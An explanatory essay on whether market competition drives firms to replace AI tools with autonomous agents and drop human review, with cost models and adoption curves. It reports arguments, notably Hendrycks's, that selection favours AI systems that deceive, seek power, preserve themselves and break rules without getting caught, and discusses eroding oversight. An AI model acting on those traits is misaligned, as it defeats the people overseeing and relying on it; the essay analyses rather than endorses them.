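# Does competition push industry toward autonomous AI agents, and does uneven adoption count against rapid progress?

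## The claim, the objection and the terms

A phone's route planner and a self-driving car both use software to compare and rank routes, but the planner leaves the driver to choose a route and drive it, while the car does both itself. Since the early 2010s, people who study the risks of advanced AI have argued over whether AI will mostly advise or mostly act. One argument is that competition favours systems that act on their own, so industry after industry will drift toward them. The usual objection is that most firms still use few such systems or none. The usual reply is that adoption is uneven, and the places that already use these systems show what will happen elsewhere.

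A tool, such as the route planner, is an AI system that gives a person information or a draft and leaves the action to that person. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. Autonomy is how much a system does between one human decision and the next, so it comes in degrees. A car that drives itself across a city after being given an address has a lot of autonomy, and one that carries paying passengers all day without instructions from its owner has more. A human in the loop is a person who must approve or correct a system's output before it takes effect.

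A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards, not from hand-written rules. Learning is separate from acting autonomously. A route planner that forecasts traffic with a learned model can still be a tool, while a hand-written script that restarts a crashed server without human approval acts on its own. A history of hand-written trading programs may therefore show firms handing over decisions to software, but it is weaker evidence about learned systems.

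Usage of the word "agent" is looser than this. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition in their survey of the research. OpenAI's definition is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's turns on whether a language model directs its own process and its own use of other software. Autonomy is only one of the five dimensions by which Lassiter and Bent sort agents; the others are interaction with an environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time. A program that looks something up on the web and a program that pursues an objective alone for hours can both carry the label, so two firms that report "using agents" may be doing very different things. (Engineers also use "tool" for a function that an agent can call, such as a web search, which is a different sense of the word.)

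### Where the argument came from

Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, worked out the tool idea in an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype. The emails, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) made public, were about the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the danger from machines far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky sketched an advanced AI as a short program that predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores that outcome against what the user asked for, and reports the best action without carrying it out. He wrote that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you connect the car to it, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

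Tallinn answered with an early form of the competition argument. He suggested that adding a loop that acts on the program's recommendations would be trivial, and that groups with rival systems would be under enormous strategic pressure to cut the time a system spends waiting for the next human. Karnofsky granted the pressure but doubted that it was relevant. In the scenario he had in mind, the first reckless owner of such a system would probably win outright, and even a greedy owner would not want to let it loose. He wrote that people do not connect software to the world until they are very confident that doing so is safe. By the end, he thought that he and Tallinn disagreed less about computer science than about philosophy and how people would be likely to use such an AI. How people use AI can be observed, at least in part, so records of what firms do bear on a dispute that began over program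 design.

A year later, Karnofsky (2012) made the distinction more exact in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Both a tool and an agent first calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent executes A. Programmers can stop at the summary wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, and Karnofsky held that they could do this in most or all of the software of the day. He therefore expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, and thought it far safer in that form.

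Karnofsky also answered the objection that people would build agents to outrace one another. He wrote that a programmer who did so would be setting aside conventional wisdom about safety out of shortsighted greed, and that the remedy would be security measures against launching unsafe agents. This answer addresses a reckless individual better than it addresses a market in which each firm takes a small step that looks safe. In the same post, he described how developers could take such steps, giving a tool more autonomy in collecting data by skipping particular human reviews once it was clear that the process worked.

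Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, made the case against Karnofsky's default in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. "Want" is figurative, since the pressure is on the people who build and buy the systems. Gwern argues that agents are worth more economically because they remove the human step, and that they also become more intelligent because a system that can choose its own data and computations learns better. He mostly has in mind agents that learn from rewards, so the essay treats acting and learning together. He concludes that users will prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse. He allows that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop adoption, "but the pressure will always be there".

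That last clause gives a direction but no rate, which limits what adoption figures can show. Ten years of slow adoption would not refute it, and fast adoption might have some other cause. A claim that industries *will* drift toward agents within some period is stronger and easier to test, but it needs support beyond the existence of competitive pressure.

Gwern also questions how firm the line between tool and agent is in practice. If many drivers follow a route planner's directions without thinking, the planner changes the traffic itself, and "drivers become appendages of the 'Tool' AI". Similarly, a human who approves everything an AI proposes is only formally in the loop. This complicates the evidence, because a firm can still require human approval when its staff no longer read what they approve.

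In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016), a post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky later recalled having guessed that AI experts had strong reasons not to worry about the risks, and that the tool-agent distinction was a strong candidate for one. He gave up that guess after getting to know the field better. This change is narrower than people sometimes suppose, because doubting that experts had a good reason for calm doesn't require accepting that competition will turn tools into agents.

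### The objection and the reply

The objection from low adoption predates the current generation of agents. Around 2022, Gwern took up a forum question about why deep learning, the training of large neural networks that underlies current AI, had produced so little visible economic value. He partly rejected the premise, arguing that much of the value was in products people already used, such as translation services and phone cameras, where nobody noticed the change. He gave several reasons for the lack of wholly new products, among them that the future is already here but unevenly distributed, that chips were scarce, and that companies were cautious.

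The list also included the limits of tools. A tool has to work through a human bottleneck and fit into an existing niche, like an engine harnessed to a buggy. On this account, AI's visible impact is small partly because most AI is still in tool form, which connects the two arguments. The explanation is coherent but hard to test. Gwern remarked that a world in which deep learning delivered great hidden value would look like the actual one, but a world in which it delivered rather little would also look that way to a casual observer.

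*The Future Is Already Here, It's Just Not Evenly Distributed*, a Second Thoughts post from the end of 2024, applies to AI a phrase from the science fiction writer William Gibson, who, according to the post, appears to have first said something like it around 1990. About 300 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, and 96% of the world was not. A cancer researcher had said he was in awe of OpenAI's newest model, while the post's writer could see no significant effect on the work of any close friend outside the AI field. The post explains the gap by uneven capabilities, by users' skill and effort, and by thresholds of usefulness, the points at which a technology becomes good enough to be worth using for a given task. It also repeats a common remark, which someone who believed in slow diffusion could equally make, that if development stopped at once, people would still need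 a decade to learn how to get the value out of existing models.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton, give the main statement of that slower view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They mean the phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. The prediction depends on distinguishing several stages that each have their own speed. In slides based on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives language models as an example of a new method and an AI code editor as an example of a product; early adoption and then adaptation follow. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that methods may advance quickly while diffusion takes decades, especially in fields where mistakes are dangerous. One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*,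 accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that a gradual start makes AI continuous with past technologies. The two sides can therefore agree about current adoption and still disagree about what comes next.

### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about agents often slide between four statements:

- The capability of AI systems is rising fast.
- Firms are adopting AI fast.
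- Firms that have adopted AI are handing more autonomy to it.
- Competition is the cause of that handover.

Capability, adoption and autonomy need separate evidence. A record test score is evidence of capability, even if no firm has bought the model. The share of firms with AI subscriptions is evidence of adoption, but it could reach 100% with every employee still reading each draft before sending it. Logs in which systems work for longer between human decisions are evidence of autonomy, but they don't establish that competition caused the change. A public agency with no rivals may drop an approval step to save money, and a software vendor can loosen the checks for thousands of customers by changing a default setting.

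To show that competition is responsible, we need evidence of selection pressure. This is the tendency of competition to increase the share of firms or systems with a given trait, through growth, entry, exit and imitation. Here the trait is having no human step. Firms that drop the step should grow at the expense of firms that keep it, or firms that still have it should copy them for fear of falling behind.

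Low adoption across an economy does not show that capability has stalled or that selection pressure is weak, because the pressure could be strong in the few trades where agents work well and absent everywhere else. The "unevenly distributed" reply, if it succeeds, only removes an objection to the claim of rapid progress. It does not support that claim or the claim about competition. Support for rapid progress has to come from measurements of capability.

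### Adoption, intensity of use and diffusion

In everyday speech, "adoption" covers several different quantities. Suppose a parcel company buys an agent in March that answers customers' complaints and can issue refunds. Adoption is the decision to start using the agent, which happens once. Managers at first let it handle 50 of the 1,000 complaints that arrive each day, and by December they let it handle 600. Intensity of use, meaning how much of an adopter's work the technology does, has risen from 5% to 60%. The company would answer "yes" in both months to a survey asking whether it uses AI agents.

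Now suppose that the trade has 100 parcel companies of equal size and that ten have bought the agent. The share of all complaints that agents handle is the adoption rate multiplied by the average intensity among adopters:

$$\text{share of work} = \text{adoption rate} \times \text{intensity of use}$$

At March's intensity, agents handle 10% × 5%, or 0.5%, of the trade's complaints. At December's intensity they handle 6%, twelve times as much, although no new companies have adopted them. Adoption can also grow while agents still do little of the work. If it doubles to 20 companies and intensity stays at 5%, a headline about the doubling will be accurate, but agents will handle only 1% of the complaints.

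Diffusion is the wider process. It includes both the agent's spread to the other 90 companies and the changes they need to make to use it, such as retraining the complaints staff, connecting old customer databases and settling who pays when the agent promises a refund it should not have. These changes can take much longer than buying the agent.

None of the three quantities measures autonomy. If a clerk at the parcel company has to approve every refund, the system is working as a tool, even if it drafts the replies to all 1,000 complaints. Intensity is then at its maximum, but the system does very little between human decisions. The competition argument predicts a drift toward removing the clerk, which figures on adoption or intensity may not show at all.

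### Why the question matters for catastrophic risk

Karnofsky's safety case for tools depends on a person who can refuse to act on the AI's calculations. A cautious firm can keep that person, but doing so adds expense and delay. If rivals do without one and suffer no penalty, the cautious firm has to follow them or lose business. The share of careful firms can then fall even if no manager thinks the danger is smaller. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes reliance on tools as a "highly unstable equilibrium" for this kind of reason. If that is right, one firm's restraint may not last without rules that bind its competitors, or customers and insurers who will pay for human review.

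If diffusion takes decades, governments have more time to work out such rules and may have less need for new ones. A course page at Aalborg University applies this to Denmark, saying the country can rely more on adapting its existing regulations if AI is a normal technology, but may need entirely new institutions if AI is exceptional.

Average adoption could still be a poor measure of the danger. A catastrophe might come from the most capable systems, in which case the danger depends on the few organisations that run them and on how many checks those organisations keep. A survey in which nine in ten firms report using no agents would not show whether those few organisations were careful or reckless.

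## Theory: why competition would favour systems that act

A firm that keeps a person in the loop pays wages and accepts delays in the hope of making fewer errors. Competition favours an agent over a tool only where those wages and delays cost the firm more than the extra errors would, so the theoretical case depends on how both costs change as AI improves.

### The human step as a bottleneck

According to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, repeatedly speeding up only one part of a process helps less each time, because the rest takes up a growing share of the total time. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern applies the rule to people who oversee software. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast.

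Suppose that a job takes *w* minutes of work and *r* minutes of review. Removing the review speeds the job up by a factor of

$$\frac{w+r}{w} = 1 + \frac{r}{w}$$

If a job takes 60 minutes of work and 15 of review, removing the review cuts the total from 75 minutes to 60, which makes the job 1.25 times as fast. If an AI system does the work in 3 minutes and the review still takes 15, removing the review cuts the total from 18 minutes to 3, which makes the job six times as fast. The firm saves 15 minutes in both cases, but the review's share of the total time has grown from a fifth to five-sixths.

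The same thing happens to costs. If the worker and the reviewer each cost $40 an hour, the original job costs $50, of which $10 pays for the review, so skipping the review would save 20%. If AI then does the work for $1, the job costs $11 with the review and $1 without it. A firm with a good reputation might survive a rival that is 20% cheaper, but it would need very loyal customers to survive one that is 91% cheaper. Gwern concludes that better AI raises the gain from replacing the overseer. Eventually a firm may accept a system that is worse in many respects because it is much cheaper or faster.

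The volume of work adds to the pressure. The AI system finishes twenty jobs an hour, and a reviewer who needs 15 minutes per job can check only four, so each copy of the system needs five reviewers. As an example, Gwern writes that the US Air Force found it very hard to hire and keep enough people to oversee its drones, and that there were signs that operational pressure was leading the overseers to approve decisions without properly checking them.

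The sixfold figure overstates the pressure in many trades, though, because it measures delay, and a firm can hire more reviewers to work in parallel. Each customer then waits 15 minutes longer, but the firm can complete as many jobs as before. If customers don't mind the wait, only the $10 matters.

Amdahl's law also applies to the steps that remain once the review is removed. If the job is part of a repair that waits two days for a spare part, removing the review cuts the total from 2,898 minutes to 2,883, a speed-up of half a percent. AI can also speed up the review, and if better software cuts it from 15 minutes to 3, removing it only doubles the speed of the job itself. The argument is therefore strongest for work that comes in large volumes and has no other slow step, such as high-speed trading.

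### What a review has to be worth

Speed and wages are only half of the calculation, since the review also prevents errors. Let *c* be the cost of a review, including any harm from the delay, and let *L* be the average loss from an error. If errors occur at rate $e_0$ with the review and $e_1$ without it, dropping the review pays when

$$c > (e_1 - e_0)\,L$$

If the $10 review cuts errors from 2% of jobs to 0.5%, the firm spends $1,000 per 100 jobs to prevent 1.5 errors, or about $667 per error. Dropping the review saves the firm money if an error costs less than that. A mistaken refund on a pair of shoes costs much less, while a wrong dose of medicine probably costs far more.

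Better AI raises the amount an error must cost before review is worthwhile. If error rates fall tenfold, to 0.2% without the review and 0.05% with it, the same $10 review costs about $6,667 per error prevented. Progress in AI therefore weakens the case for review, because the review becomes a larger part of the total cost and the reviewer has fewer errors to find.

The reviewer's skill matters as well. Gwern argues that people who only supervise lose their skill and may eventually introduce more errors than they correct. He cites competitive chess between human-computer teams as one case, and doubts whether a human pilot who oversees an autopilot still makes flying safer on balance. If an inattentive reviewer cuts errors only from 2% to 1.5%, the break-even loss per error rises from $667 to $2,000. A reviewer who adds more errors than they catch isn't worth paying, however large the loss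 per error, unless the law requires one.

Firms can also apply the rule job by job. A retailer might let an agent settle small refunds and send large ones to a clerk, then raise the limit as the error rate falls. The theory therefore predicts that an industry will switch from tools to agents gradually rather than all at once.

The rule uses the loss to the firm, which may be much smaller than the total loss. Suppose an error costs a customer $5,000 and the firm pays $500 of that in compensation. At the original error rates, the review prevents $75 of expected harm per job, but the firm would bear only $7.50 of that harm. So the firm saves money by dropping a $10 review that is worth $75 to its customers. A law that made it pay the full $5,000 would reverse the decision.

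Rare disasters are harder to deal with, because firms learn about losses largely from experience. Suppose that one unreviewed job in ten million causes $100 million of damage that review would have prevented. The expected loss is $10 a job, the same as the price of the review. A firm that handles 100,000 jobs a year without review would have such a disaster once a century on average, and about nine such firms in ten would get through a decade without one. During that decade, they would look better run than their careful rivals. Bankruptcy makes this worse, since a firm worth $5 million can't pay for $100 million of damage and has little financial reason to insure against the other $95 million.

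### Does an agent always do at least as well as a tool?

Gwern also offers what he calls a "trivial proof" that agents can match or beat tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, including giving advice and then doing nothing. It can therefore match the tool by giving only advice where action does not help, and do better where action does help.

This is true of the best possible agent, but the agent a firm actually buys may choose badly from its larger set of options. Gwern himself says the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon for exploration to be worthwhile.

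A made-up example shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 customer complaints, and letting the agent act alone saves $2 in each of 900 cases and loses $50 in each of the other 100. An agent that always acts saves $1,800 and loses $5,000, so the firm would do better with a tool that left every case to a clerk. An agent that recognises all 100 bad cases and passes them to the clerk saves the full $1,800. To break even, it has to recognise 64 of them, because the 36 it misses lose $1,800. An agent may handle ordinary complaints very well and still be poor at spotting the ones it should leave alone. If the bad cases are rare, it will also have few examples to learn from.

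Learning from mistakes can also do harm. An agent can lose a video game a million times with almost no harm done, but an agent learning which wire transfers to refuse may have to make some bad ones first. Training in simulation helps if the simulation resembles the real work closely enough.

The proof also assumes that a power the agent never uses costs nothing. In practice, a criminal who takes control of a system that can send payments can steal money directly, whereas one who takes control of an advisory system still has to fool the person who reads the advice. An insurer may charge more for the first system even if it has never sent a payment, and a regulator may demand a licence. If these costs exceed what the agent earns by acting, the larger set of options makes the firm worse off.

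Real agents should still come closer to the ideal one in the proof as they get better at recognising when to hold back and as firms find ways to limit the damage from misuse. The proof gives no reason to think they are close now.

### Learning by acting

Gwern puts more weight on his other argument, that systems learn better when they choose their own data. If he is right, agents should give better answers than tools, even though tools are built for that task.

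Choosing which tests to run can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a new alloy cracks. If it tests samples at random temperatures, it needs on the order of 1,000 tests to find the cracking point to within about a degree. If it uses each result to choose the next test, it can start at 500 degrees, move to 250 or 750, and keep halving the range. Ten tests are enough, because halving 1,000 degrees ten times leaves a range of about one degree. Gwern cites a theoretical result of this form for a toy problem. To bring the error down to ε, a learner that picks its examples needs a number proportional to log(1/ε), while a passive learner needs a number proportional to 1/ε.

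Some skills may be nearly impossible to learn passively. A large collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, so a system that studied it would have no example of success to learn from. A system that can try its best guess, observe the result and try again can make progress. Gwern's other main case is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human players' moves, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. He also notes that programs trained only on human games can make serious mistakes in positions that no sensible human would reach.

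Gwern concedes that systems that act are harder to build, may need more data in some respects and can take far more computing power to train. He still expects them to win in the long run, by a margin that widens as hardware improves and tasks get harder.

The difficulty is that "acting" here covers both the choices a system makes about its own computation and learning, and decisions it carries out without human approval. Most of the actions on Gwern's list are of the first kind, such as deciding which part of an image to examine, how long to keep computing or which training examples to study next. None of these requires a firm to give up human approval. A medical system can choose its own training images and still leave every diagnosis to a doctor. AlphaGo learned by playing millions of moves, but its owner could have it recommend a move and let a person decide whether to play it.

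One of his commercial examples has the same limitation. YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that learned from the later effects of its recommendations, and the lead researcher called this the largest single improvement from a launch in two years. In both versions the software recommended videos and the viewer chose what to watch, so the gain came from a better way of learning and did not require removing a person.

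Conversely, developers can build an agent on top of a system that learned passively. Gwern admits he had thought the idea of a tool behaving like an agent was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, could imitate an agent.

The argument does apply to autonomy where learning requires real-world experiments. If a person must approve each trial of a new price, delivery route or chemical mixture, the system learns only as fast as that person can work. A firm that allows 1,000 unapproved trials a day will collect far more evidence than one that allows 20 approved ones. The firm that requires approval can still learn from what its staff and customers do with the system's advice, much as Google Maps receives traffic data after drivers follow its routes. The advantage from acting should be largest where results come back quickly, mistakes do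 little damage and rivals can't easily obtain the same data.

### From one firm's advantage to an industry's drift

A cost advantage for some firms does not mean that the industry changes soon. Suppose that an industry contains firms that use agents and firms that use tools, and that the first group's sales grow faster by *s* a year. If *x* is the agent users' share of the market, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = s\,x(1-x)$$

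Economists and biologists both use this equation. The share changes slowly when *x* is near zero, because few firms have the advantage, and slowly again near one, because few firms are left to lose ground. Its solution takes a simple form in terms of the odds, *x*/(1−*x*), which grow at the constant rate *s*. The time to go from a share $x_0$ to a share $x_1$ is

$$t = \frac{1}{s}\left[\ln\frac{x_1}{1-x_1} - \ln\frac{x_0}{1-x_0}\right]$$

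For agent users to grow from 5% to 50% of the market, their odds must rise from 1/19 to 1, which takes ln 19 / *s* years, or about 2.94 / *s*. That is about 59 years with a growth advantage of 5% a year (*s* = 0.05) and about 6 years with an advantage of 50%. After the first ten years, agent users would have 8% of the market in the slow case and 89% in the fast one. An observer of the slow case might easily conclude that there was no selection pressure.

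A large saving on one task can still give a small *s*. The firm that cut the cost of a job from $11 to $1 saved 91%, but if such jobs make up 2% of its total costs, those costs fall by only 1.8%. The firm may also pay the saving out to its owners instead of using it to grow. *s* can even be negative, because firms that drop the review should shrink where errors cost more than the break-even loss, and selection then favours the tool.

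A practice can spread through imitation as well as through the growth of the firms that use it. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that markets can select profitable practices even when no manager knows how to maximise profit. Firms that happen to make a profit survive, and uncertain managers copy whatever the successful firms seem to be doing. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed this into formal models in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their account, firms follow routines, which work somewhat like genes. Unlike an animal, though, a firm with disappointing results can search for a new routine, and may copy one from a competitor.

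Imitation fits into the equation easily. Suppose that tool users notice agent users in proportion to the agent users' market share, and switch at a rate *m*. The equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (s+m)\,x(1-x)$$

With *m* at 0.45, the time falls from 59 years to 6, even though agents' advantage, *s*, is still 0.05. New firms speed adoption most at the start, because they don't have to wait for an example to copy and have no reviewers to dismiss. If new firms that all use agents take 3% of the tool users' business each year, going from 5% to 50% takes about 15 years with *s* at 0.05 and no imitation.

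However, imitation makes adoption weaker evidence of advantage. Managers can copy a fashionable practice that does nothing for profits, or copy only the visible part of a good one. A rival may see that the market leader has dismissed its reviewers but not see the checks that the leader built first. If an industry moves to agents in six years, either agents gave a large advantage or managers copied one another quickly even though the advantage was small. The adoption curve alone can't distinguish these explanations, so *s* has to be estimated from data on how much faster the adopting firms grew.

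### Natural selection or breeding?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety takes the selection argument much further, with a story he calls speculative and far from certain. In his story, people at first check AI output carefully. After months or years in which nothing needs correcting, firms drop the checks to save money. A company whose AI has written successful advertisements from detailed instructions then finds it more efficient to ask for a whole campaign. Open-ended jobs like this give firms a reason to let AI control bank accounts and other AI systems, and hire and fire people. Firms and countries that hold back lose to less cautious rivals.

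Hendrycks argues that competition will also favour AI systems that deceive people, seek power and preserve themselves, traits he calls selfishness. He reasons that an AI that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" will generally outperform one that follows "never break the law", because it has more options, and that firms will copy the designs that perform best. More generally, he argues that natural selection acts on any population whose members vary, pass on their traits and differ in success, and that AI systems meet all three conditions.

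The claim that competition makes firms delegate more is separate from the claim that it makes AI systems selfish. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich mainly attack the second claim in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They point out that dog breeding also meets the three conditions for natural selection, yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs, because aggressive animals did not get to reproduce. The traits that selection favours depend on who does the selecting. So far people have decided which AI systems to develop, approve and release, and most of them want systems that do as they are told.

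Boudry and Friederich also argue that markets are a poor match for natural selection in the wild. Engineers have some foresight and make large jumps in design, whereas evolution mostly takes small steps. Companies also borrow ideas from competitors, which mixes lines of descent and weakens selection on any single one. But in Alchian's account, the same borrowing speeds up the spread of a practice. Markets can therefore be very good at spreading a habit such as dropping human review, even if they are a bad model of Darwinian evolution.

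Their historical cases bear more directly on delegation. Aviation became safer over decades of competition, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers cared about safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. They say nuclear power also became safer, although critics had expected competition to erode its standards. Under the break-even rule, a disaster in either industry costs the firm responsible a great deal, so careful firms need not lose.

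Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and engineers understand its inner workings less well than those of a reactor. Aviation is also an awkward model for people who want to keep humans in the loop, since pressure for safety favours keeping them only while they make fewer mistakes than the machine or catch enough of its mistakes.

Two biologists and an AI researcher then took Hendrycks's side in a paper on "evolvable AI". Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes their objection that nobody controls the breeding centrally. Where anyone can copy and modify a model, users, hobbyists and competitors all select for different things, and markets can reward reaching customers early over safety. Boudry answers that selection by many people with different tastes is still breeding, and that thousands of breeders produced the dogs and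 crops of the Middle Ages. He adds that if some people select AI systems for addictiveness or attack, the harm comes from human intentions.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, and that testing behaviour is a poor way to find rare catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that relying on behaviour carries some risk, but replies that dog breeders worked from outward traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The comparison is weaker for the most dangerous cases, because one dog that turns on its owner can do only limited damage and gives breeders a warning, while a failure like the one-in-ten-million disaster above could do far more damage with no warning.

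The drift toward agents hardly depends on who is right in this exchange, though. In Boudry's breeding analogy, people select AI systems for usefulness and obedience, and managers will stop checking an obedient system. If Boudry and Friederich are right, reviewers will find fewer errors, so firms will have less reason to pay reviewers. Their argument gives some reassurance about what the agents will be like, but it may even strengthen the case that firms will use them.

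### Bounded services and specialists

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI does not have to be an independent agent. He describes it as a growing collection of services that perform tasks for people. In his account, agents are one product among many, and people can build highly capable systems without them. OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month later. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years*, Drexler wrote that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated, but that his general model fitted the new reality quite well.

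His later essay *The Resource Frame*, which he revised in January 2026, relates this to selection. Developers keep the parameters, designs and training methods that perform tasks well, and a system's own survival is not among the things they reward. Many applications already combine several models, which run when a job needs them and stop afterwards, with no single lasting entity in charge. For large undertakings Drexler proposes an arrangement that he compares to an ordinary organisation:

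- some AI systems draw up alternative plans;
- other systems evaluate the plans, and human decision-makers choose one or ask for changes;
- further systems carry out specific tasks, with limits on their authority and resources;
- monitoring systems report the results.

Each system can be as intelligent as its builders can make it, because the limits apply only to what it may do.

Drexler says that he needs to show only that some designs of this kind are possible, whereas his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent. That is fair if the dispute is over whether capable AI *must* be dangerous. Competition raises the separate question of whether firms will choose the bounded design when a less bounded one is cheaper. The human decision in Drexler's arrangement takes time, as a review does, and rivals could gain by removing it.

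How much they could gain depends on how often the decision comes up. Suppose a manager spends 15 minutes approving a plan that covers 100 jobs, each of which takes an AI system 3 minutes. The approval adds 9 seconds to each job, so removing it speeds the work up by only 5%. If a person spent 15 minutes reviewing every job, removing the reviews would make the work six times as fast. Drexler's arrangement could therefore survive strong competition if one approval covers enough work. But the system now completes 100 jobs between human decisions instead of one, so its autonomy has risen a hundredfold even though a person is still in charge. The systems that carry out the plan also count as agents if nobody approves their individual steps. Drexler's case is therefore a much stronger argument against open-ended agents than against agents in general.

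Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argued for a similar division of labour with Ben Edelman in a 2022 essay, *AI Will Change the World, but Won't Take It Over by Playing "3-Dimensional Chess"*. They thought an AI system that pursues a long-term goal by itself should be compared with people who use AI systems for shorter, well-defined jobs. Distant outcomes depend so much on chance that extra calculation soon stops helping, so the independent system would have little advantage in strategy. People could leave the well-defined parts to specialised systems and keep the long-range decisions for themselves.

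The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives one answer in a passage of *Superintelligence* that Gwern quotes. The economy contains so many kinds of task that some would change before anyone finished building special software for each. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2014, because a developer can give one general language model many specialised roles by changing its instructions. Making specialists easier to build helps Barak's side, but it also makes them easier to connect. If one system reads an invoice, another checks it against the order and a third pays it, with nobody approving any step, the firm has an agent made of specialists.

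Barak and Edelman's point about strategy may still hold for decisions such as whether to enter a new market, where feedback takes years and chance plays a large part. But most of what firms pay people to do is more routine. Handling a claim, fixing a software bug or reordering stock takes minutes or days and usually has a result that someone can check. To win this work, an agent needs to be cheap and reliable enough that the firm profits from removing the reviewer, but it doesn't need superior long-range strategy.

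## Theory: how fast progress can leave adoption uneven

Agents become cheap and reliable enough to work without a reviewer sooner in some firms than in others. A retailer can let an agent settle small refunds long before a hospital can let one choose doses. If these gaps are long, AI can improve quickly for years while most firms still have no good use for an agent.

### The threshold model

Suppose that each firm adopts agents as soon as AI capability passes the firm's own threshold of usefulness, and that the thresholds follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let *k* be current capability, μ the average threshold and σ the standard deviation of the thresholds, which measures how widely they are spread. The share of firms that have adopted is then

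$$\text{share} = \Phi\left(\frac{k-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal probability, meaning the fraction of a bell curve that lies below a given point. It is convenient to count capability in doublings. If an AI system can finish tasks that take a person one hour, one doubling brings it to two-hour tasks and three doublings bring it to eight-hour tasks.

Suppose 10% of firms use agents in each of two economies, and capability rises by three doublings a year in both. Firms' adoption thresholds follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 3 doublings in the first economy and 12 in the second. The lowest tenth of a bell curve ends 1.28 standard deviations below the middle, so capability starts 3.8 doublings short of the average threshold in the first economy and 15.4 short in the second. A year later, capability is 0.8 doublings short in the first economy, or 0.28 standard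 deviations, and 39% of firms have adopted agents. In the second, it is 12.4 doublings short, or 1.03 standard deviations, and 15% of firms have adopted them.

| | Spread of 3 doublings | Spread of 12 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 10% |
| After 1 year | 39% | 15% |
| After 2 years | 76% | 22% |
| After 5 years | over 99% | 49% |

A survey at the start would find 10% adoption in both economies. That figure doesn't refute rapid progress, because AI is improving equally fast in both. Rapid progress doesn't guarantee rapid adoption either. In the second economy, capability grows 64-fold in two years, but 78% of firms still don't use agents.

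Later adoption figures can't by themselves show whether AI is advancing quickly through widely spread thresholds or slowly through close ones. The time adoption takes to go from one share to another depends only on the ratio of the spread of thresholds to the yearly rise in capability. If capability rose by just three-quarters of a doubling a year and the spread were 3 doublings, adoption would go through exactly the same 10%, 15% and 22%.

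The model also assumes that firms adopt agents as soon as they become useful. Suppose instead that firms in the first economy need two years to reorganise after an agent becomes useful to them. The 10% who use agents today crossed their thresholds two years ago, and by now 76% have crossed. If AI stopped improving now, adoption would still climb to 76% over the next two years. Without the delay, it would stay at 10%. "Already here, just unevenly distributed" is therefore a fairly accurate description only of the economy with the delay.

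In the model, competition lowers firms' thresholds for adoption. A firm that would have waited for a better agent may buy today's if its rivals are undercutting it. If this pressure lowers the average threshold by one doubling a year, adoption grows as if capability rose by four doublings a year instead of three, and the second economy reaches 27% adoption after two years instead of 22%.

### What pushes the thresholds apart

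Differences in the cost of errors can by themselves produce a wide spread in adoption dates. Under the break-even rule, a firm drops human review once it costs more than the errors it prevents. Suppose that every doubling of capability halves those errors. A firm that loses $1 million per error then needs an error rate 10,000 times lower than a firm that loses $100. That takes 13.3 more doublings, or 4.4 years at three doublings a year. If errors halve only with every second doubling, it takes almost nine years. A system that can do a job may still fail at it too often, which Narayanan and Kapoor call the "capability-reliability gap" and regard as a major barrier to useful agents.

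AI systems are also much better at some tasks than at others, and the tasks they do well aren't always the ones people find easy. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a 2026 essay from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, argues that AI has improved much more slowly at operating websites than at writing code because websites are harder to practise on, even though software can check the result in both cases. Developers can have a thousand copies of a model practise the same coding problem at once, but they can't send a thousand copies through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them. Developers can build imitation websites for practice, but this takes a lot of labour. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, a 2026 blog post, describes models as extraordinarily uneven even within software engineering, with worse judgement than an intern's in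 many areas.

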